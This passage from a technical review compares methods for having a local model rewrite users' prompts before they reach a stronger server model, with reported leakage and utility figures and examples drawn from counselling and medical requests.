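*Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) bases its rewriting on contextual integrity. It treats a detail as appropriate to send if the server needs it for the task, even if the detail is sensitive, and as inappropriate otherwise. In the paper's example, a peanut allergy matters when someone asks for hiking snacks but not when they want a program to rename files.

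They built a test set of 3,167 requests, most of them synthetic, with each detail marked as essential or as sensitive but unnecessary. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model by trial and error. The model produced several rewrites of each request, and a formula scored them:

- If any unnecessary sensitive detail survives, the score is −1.
- Otherwise, the score rises with the share of essential details kept and falls if the rewrite is too long.

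Training needs both the penalty for leaks and the reward for essential details. Without the penalty, the model learned to copy most of the request, and without the reward it removed too much, keeping only 29.9% of the essential details in medical questions.

The comparison's baselines are "Direct LLM", which sends the full request to GPT-4o, and "Local Only", which sends nothing. These results use Llama 3.1 8B to write the final replies.

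| Method | General requests: as good as GPT-4o | Medical questions: correct | Medical questions leaking an unnecessary detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct LLM | 100% by definition | 79.5% | Everything sent |
| Local Only | 87.2% | 60.7% | Nothing sent |
| PAPILLON | 92.2% | 49.2% | 46.7% |
| The new rewriter | 94.3% | 66.7% | 4.2% |

On medical questions, PAPILLON did worse than the local model alone. If a prompt leaves out a decisive symptom, the reply can be a confident answer to a different question, and the local model may then drop its own correct answer. The new rewriter avoided this, but it closed only about a third of the gap between the local model and GPT-4o.

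The benefit also shrank as the local model improved. Averaged over both kinds of request, the rewriter added 12.5 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter local model, 10.1 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 6.6 with Llama 3.1 8B. Laptop and server models have both improved a lot since these three were released, so the gain today could be larger or smaller.

The 4.2% in the table covers details that survive in the same or similar words. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini look for subtler leaks, and it found at least one problem in 68.4% of the new rewriter's prompts and 76.4% of PAPILLON's. The most common problem was a combination of clues that could identify someone. GPT-4o-mini may have flagged some details that the task needed, but the difference shows how much a measure based on wording can miss.

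One example is close to counselling. A user whose father has schizophrenia wants to tell their partner about it without scaring them off, and mentions being out of work and running through their savings. The rewriter removes the details about work and savings but keeps the father's diagnosis, because the question is about it. It also changes the user's worry from scaring the partner off to causing the partner distress. A counsellor would notice the difference, because the user is afraid of being left.

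Rewriting can also add details. About 7% of all the rewrites contained a sensitive detail that was not in the original. In one medical question, the rewriter added that a sick child had a pet Chihuahua. An invented medicine or symptom could do harm, and the user may never see the rewritten prompt.

### Hiding the purpose of the task

A request can reveal a secret even with all the names and numbers removed. If a health authority asks how to divide scarce supplies among hospitals, the provider may guess that an epidemic has started. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces PriCon, a system that turns the task into a different problem with the same mathematical structure.

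Suppose there are two units of medicine. Hospital A needs two and each missing unit costs 3 points of harm. Hospital B needs one and going without costs 5. The local model can redraw this as a route with two stages:

- In the first stage, giving A zero, one or two units becomes a link that costs 6, 3 or 0.
- In the second, giving B zero units or one becomes a link that costs 5 or 0, but the free link is open only if a unit is left.

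The cheapest route costs 3 and gives each hospital one unit. The local model describes the problem to the server as finding the cheapest path through a communications network, and leaves out the real numbers. The server returns a method, and the local model applies it to the hospitals.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks such as budgeting, logic puzzles and coding. They asked the server's model to guess each task's setting and what the user wanted to compute. After ordinary removal of sensitive values, its first guess was right 93% to 99% of the time. Hiding the request among 20 decoys reduced that rate to between 3% and 30%, and PriCon's full disguise reduced it to 0%. Every method still solved all the tasks. Compared with sending the task directly, PriCon needed about seven exchanges with the server instead of one, and roughly four to five times as many tokens.

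This works when the answer depends on the structure of the question rather than its subject matter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it suits questions about a particular medicine poorly, and it suits most counselling poorly too. Solving a network-routing problem, for example, would not show a user how to tell a manager about drinking. A user could pretend to ask on behalf of a character in a novel, as one woman in Kwesi and colleagues' interviews did, but the server would still receive the user's story.

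### Veilmind-4B

Liu and colleagues based their system, Veilmind-4B, on their measurements of how much worse an answer gets when a user leaves out a detail. They used a larger model to write worked examples of good rewriting and trained Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a phone, to imitate them. Veilmind-4B works in three stages.

1. **Extract.** The model lists sensitive statements, such as "The user drives a school bus."
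2. **Sanitise.** It keeps, removes or replaces each one, depending on what the user is trying to do, and rewrites the request.
3. **Restore.** It puts the withheld details back into the server's answer.

In privacy mode, the model hides everything it can without making the request incoherent, while in utility mode it keeps whatever the answer depends on. Training raised the share of sensitive statements that the extraction stage finds from 52.4% to 72.7%. In privacy mode, 40.5% of statements leak, and a judge rates 66.0% of answers at least as good as the answer to the full request. In utility mode, 86.8% of answers meet that standard, but 72.8% of statements leak.

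These figures make it possible to work out where the leaks come from. The model misses 27.3% of statements, and these presumably pass through untouched. In privacy mode, it also deliberately keeps 17.9% of those it finds:

27.3% + (17.9% × 72.7%) = 40.3%

This is almost exactly the measured leakage. The same calculation for utility mode, where the model keeps 62.8% of what it finds, gives 73.0%. About two-thirds of the leakage in privacy mode therefore comes from statements the model did not detect, which a user who chose the stricter mode would probably not expect. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) found a similar weakness in local models that follow instructions without special training, which hid harmless general terms and missed sensitive ones.

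Veilmind's 40.5% and PAPILLON's 7.5% measure different kinds of leakage, so they don't show that Veilmind leaks five times as much. PAPILLON counts items such as names, companies and places, while Veilmind counts statements about the user's life. In the bus driver's message, PAPILLON's method counts three items (Karen, Dave and Millbrook). None of them appears in the rewritten request, so leakage is 0%. Veilmind's method might count six statements: the separation, the nightly wine, the sertraline, the bus, the town and the manager noticing. Three survive in a vaguer form, so leakage could be 50% for the same rewritten request.

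Liu and colleagues ran both systems on their own test set of 200 requests, Uprise, and on the 237 from PUPA.

| System | Uprise: leakage | Uprise: utility | PUPA: leakage | PUPA: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILLON, tuned | 32.3% | 24.0% | 2.8% | 24.9% |
| Veilmind-4B, privacy mode | 40.5% | 66.0% | 14.8% | 58.1% |
| Veilmind-4B, utility mode | 72.8% | 86.8% | 49.1% | 77.1% |

PAPILLON leaks less on both sets, but its answers are much worse. Its utility of 24.9% on PUPA is also far below the 85.5% in the original paper. Liu and colleagues used a different judge and compared each reply with an answer to the full request instead of the old ChatGPT answer in WildChat, probably making the test harder. Utility figures, like leakage figures, are therefore hard to compare across papers.

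The approach works fairly well in one Veilmind example, where a user with an avoidant attachment style, meaning that they pull away from closeness, wants to become more secure. Veilmind sends the server a question about how "someone" could develop a secure attachment style. The server returns a general guide covering several insecure styles, and the local model adapts it with advice on noticing the urge to withdraw. This works because there are only a few attachment styles, so one guide can cover them all, whereas no such guide exists for the story of a particular marriage.

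The restoration stage can also introduce errors. Another user wants a scenic drive from Belgrade to Rome, and the server, which did not receive the city names, suggests the ferry from Dubrovnik to Bari. The restored answer puts the cities back but has the ferry cross the Strait of Otranto, which lies further south, and the judge still gave it full marks.

### Why noise damages prompts

All these systems rely on a model to spot what is sensitive. Differential privacy avoids this by adding random changes to everything, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, give the version for data scrambled on the user's own device. A scrambling method *M* meets the standard if, for any two inputs *x* and *x′* and any output *y*,

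Pr[*M*(*x*) = *y*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*x′*) = *y*]

The number *ε* is the privacy budget. When it is close to zero, every input is about equally likely to produce a given output, so someone who sees the output learns almost nothing about the input. This works for a survey because the errors in thousands of people's answers cancel out and the average is still useful. But a single request for help has nothing to average, and if the server can't distinguish a message about drinking from one about gardening, it can't give advice on drinking.

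Batan Arachchige and colleagues change individual characters. Each character, from a set of 94, stays the same with probability e^*ε* ÷ (93 + e^*ε*) and otherwise becomes one of the other 93 at random.

- With *ε* = 1, only 3% of characters survive, so the text is gibberish.
- With *ε* = 6, 81% survive and a reader can guess most words. But budgets add up, so the eight letters of "drinking" use 48. The guarantee then allows one word to be e^48, or about 700 billion billion, times as likely as another to have produced the output, which rules out almost nothing.

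Besides relying on the guarantee, the researchers have the server's model repair the text, and they expect it to recover common words from context but not rare ones. In their example, it recovers "correspondence" from a badly garbled version but turns the name Harlan into "Halld". This could suit a business email, where the names are the secret. But in a counselling message, the secrets are common words such as "drinking", "divorce" and "depressed", which the model can recover.

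Other methods swap whole words for similar ones. "Stopped" and "started" appear in similar sentences, so a method that chooses substitutes by similarity could reverse the meaning of "I've stopped taking my tablets". Long messages make the problem worse. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) describes dividing a fixed privacy budget among the words of a text, so each word in a longer text gets a smaller share and needs more noise. In one collection of texts averaging 305 words, a budget of 1 per word required a total of about 304.

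In *PRIV-QA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two word-swapping methods with their own system, which replaces sensitive words and restores them afterwards. They had the server's model try to extract the sensitive information from each protected English request. The word-swapping methods blocked 30% and 38% of these attempts, and PRIV-QA blocked 86%. PRIV-QA's answers were also closer to those for the unprotected request, with an overlap score of 0.56 out of 1 compared with 0.38 and 0.40. The other two methods have no restoration step, which gives PRIV-QA some advantage in the comparison but doesn't explain their weaker protection. PRIV-QA added 60% to the response time for short exchanges and about 30% for long ones, on a data-centre processor much faster than a laptop.

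### When the conversation continues

PAPILLON and Veilmind-4B handle one request at a time, whereas someone in distress may talk for weeks. A rewriter that checks each message separately could let through a town on Monday, a job on Wednesday and a separation on Friday. Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, proposes keeping a running score for the whole conversation. Each kind of detail has a weight *w*, and the weight grows with the number of other kinds already mentioned:

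score = sum of *w* × (1 + *α* × number of other kinds)

A medical condition has a weight of 0.85, a location 0.5 and an employer 0.3. If *α* is 0.2, mentioning the condition gives a score of 0.85. Adding the town raises it to 1.62, and adding the employer raises it to 2.31. If the threshold is 2, the system would then replace names, places and employers with invented ones throughout the conversation before sending the next message.

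By then the server has already received the condition and the town, and rewriting the history cannot take them back. A provider that stored the earlier messages could compare them with the rewritten version. Panjwani tested the system on only four invented conversations.

It makes more sense to assess the whole conversation before anything leaves the device. *PrivMeSA* (2026) does this for medical consultations in which a hospital's local model queries outside models for advice. It assesses everything sent during a case together, and whether someone could link the same patient across several cases.

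*PlanTwin* (2026) sets a hard limit on total disclosure. Each new detail can only shrink the group of candidates that match what has been shared, so the system gives every detail a score and stops sharing when the total reaches a cap *τ*. If the scores are set correctly, at least a fraction e^−*τ* of the original group remains. With a million candidates and a cap of 6.9, that leaves about 1,000. A counselling conversation would eventually reach the cap, and the local model would have to continue without outside help.

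Neither approach hides the user's identity if the requests come from the user's own account. Delegation would protect identity better if requests went through a relay like the one Apple uses and weren't tied to an account, but none of the tests described here measured that combination.

### When the private part is the question

Private details are mostly unnecessary for a cover letter, where a template works nearly as well, but in counselling they are often the problem itself. The contextual-integrity rewriter, for example, kept the father's schizophrenia in the request because the server needed it. A system that follows the same rule for the bus driver should send the drinking, the medication and the job, and withhold the names and the town. The user gets good advice, but the company still receives sensitive personal information.

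A stricter rule keeps the confession private but makes the advice less useful. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, deleting health details made answers noticeably worse when people wanted personal support. Replacing the details with invented ones harmed the answers somewhat less in these cases, but the server may base its advice on the invented details.

Rewriting can also hide that a user is in danger. If someone writes that they want to die and the local model rewrites this as a question about how "a person" might cope with such feelings, the stronger model may treat it as a general question and respond with less urgency. The provider's safety systems may not detect the risk either. The local model should then show a help line immediately instead of rewriting the message.

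Delegation seems most useful for the factual questions that come up during a counselling conversation. A local model could talk with the bus driver about the divorce and ask the server only how a heavy drinker can stop safely, whether sertraline and alcohol mix, and what usually happens when a professional driver reports a drinking problem. The strong model can answer each question fully without knowing the story behind it. Siyan and colleagues similarly note that a local model need not consult the server for every request. The provider would still see the topics, and could probably infer a good deal about the person from several such questions sent from one account on the same evening.
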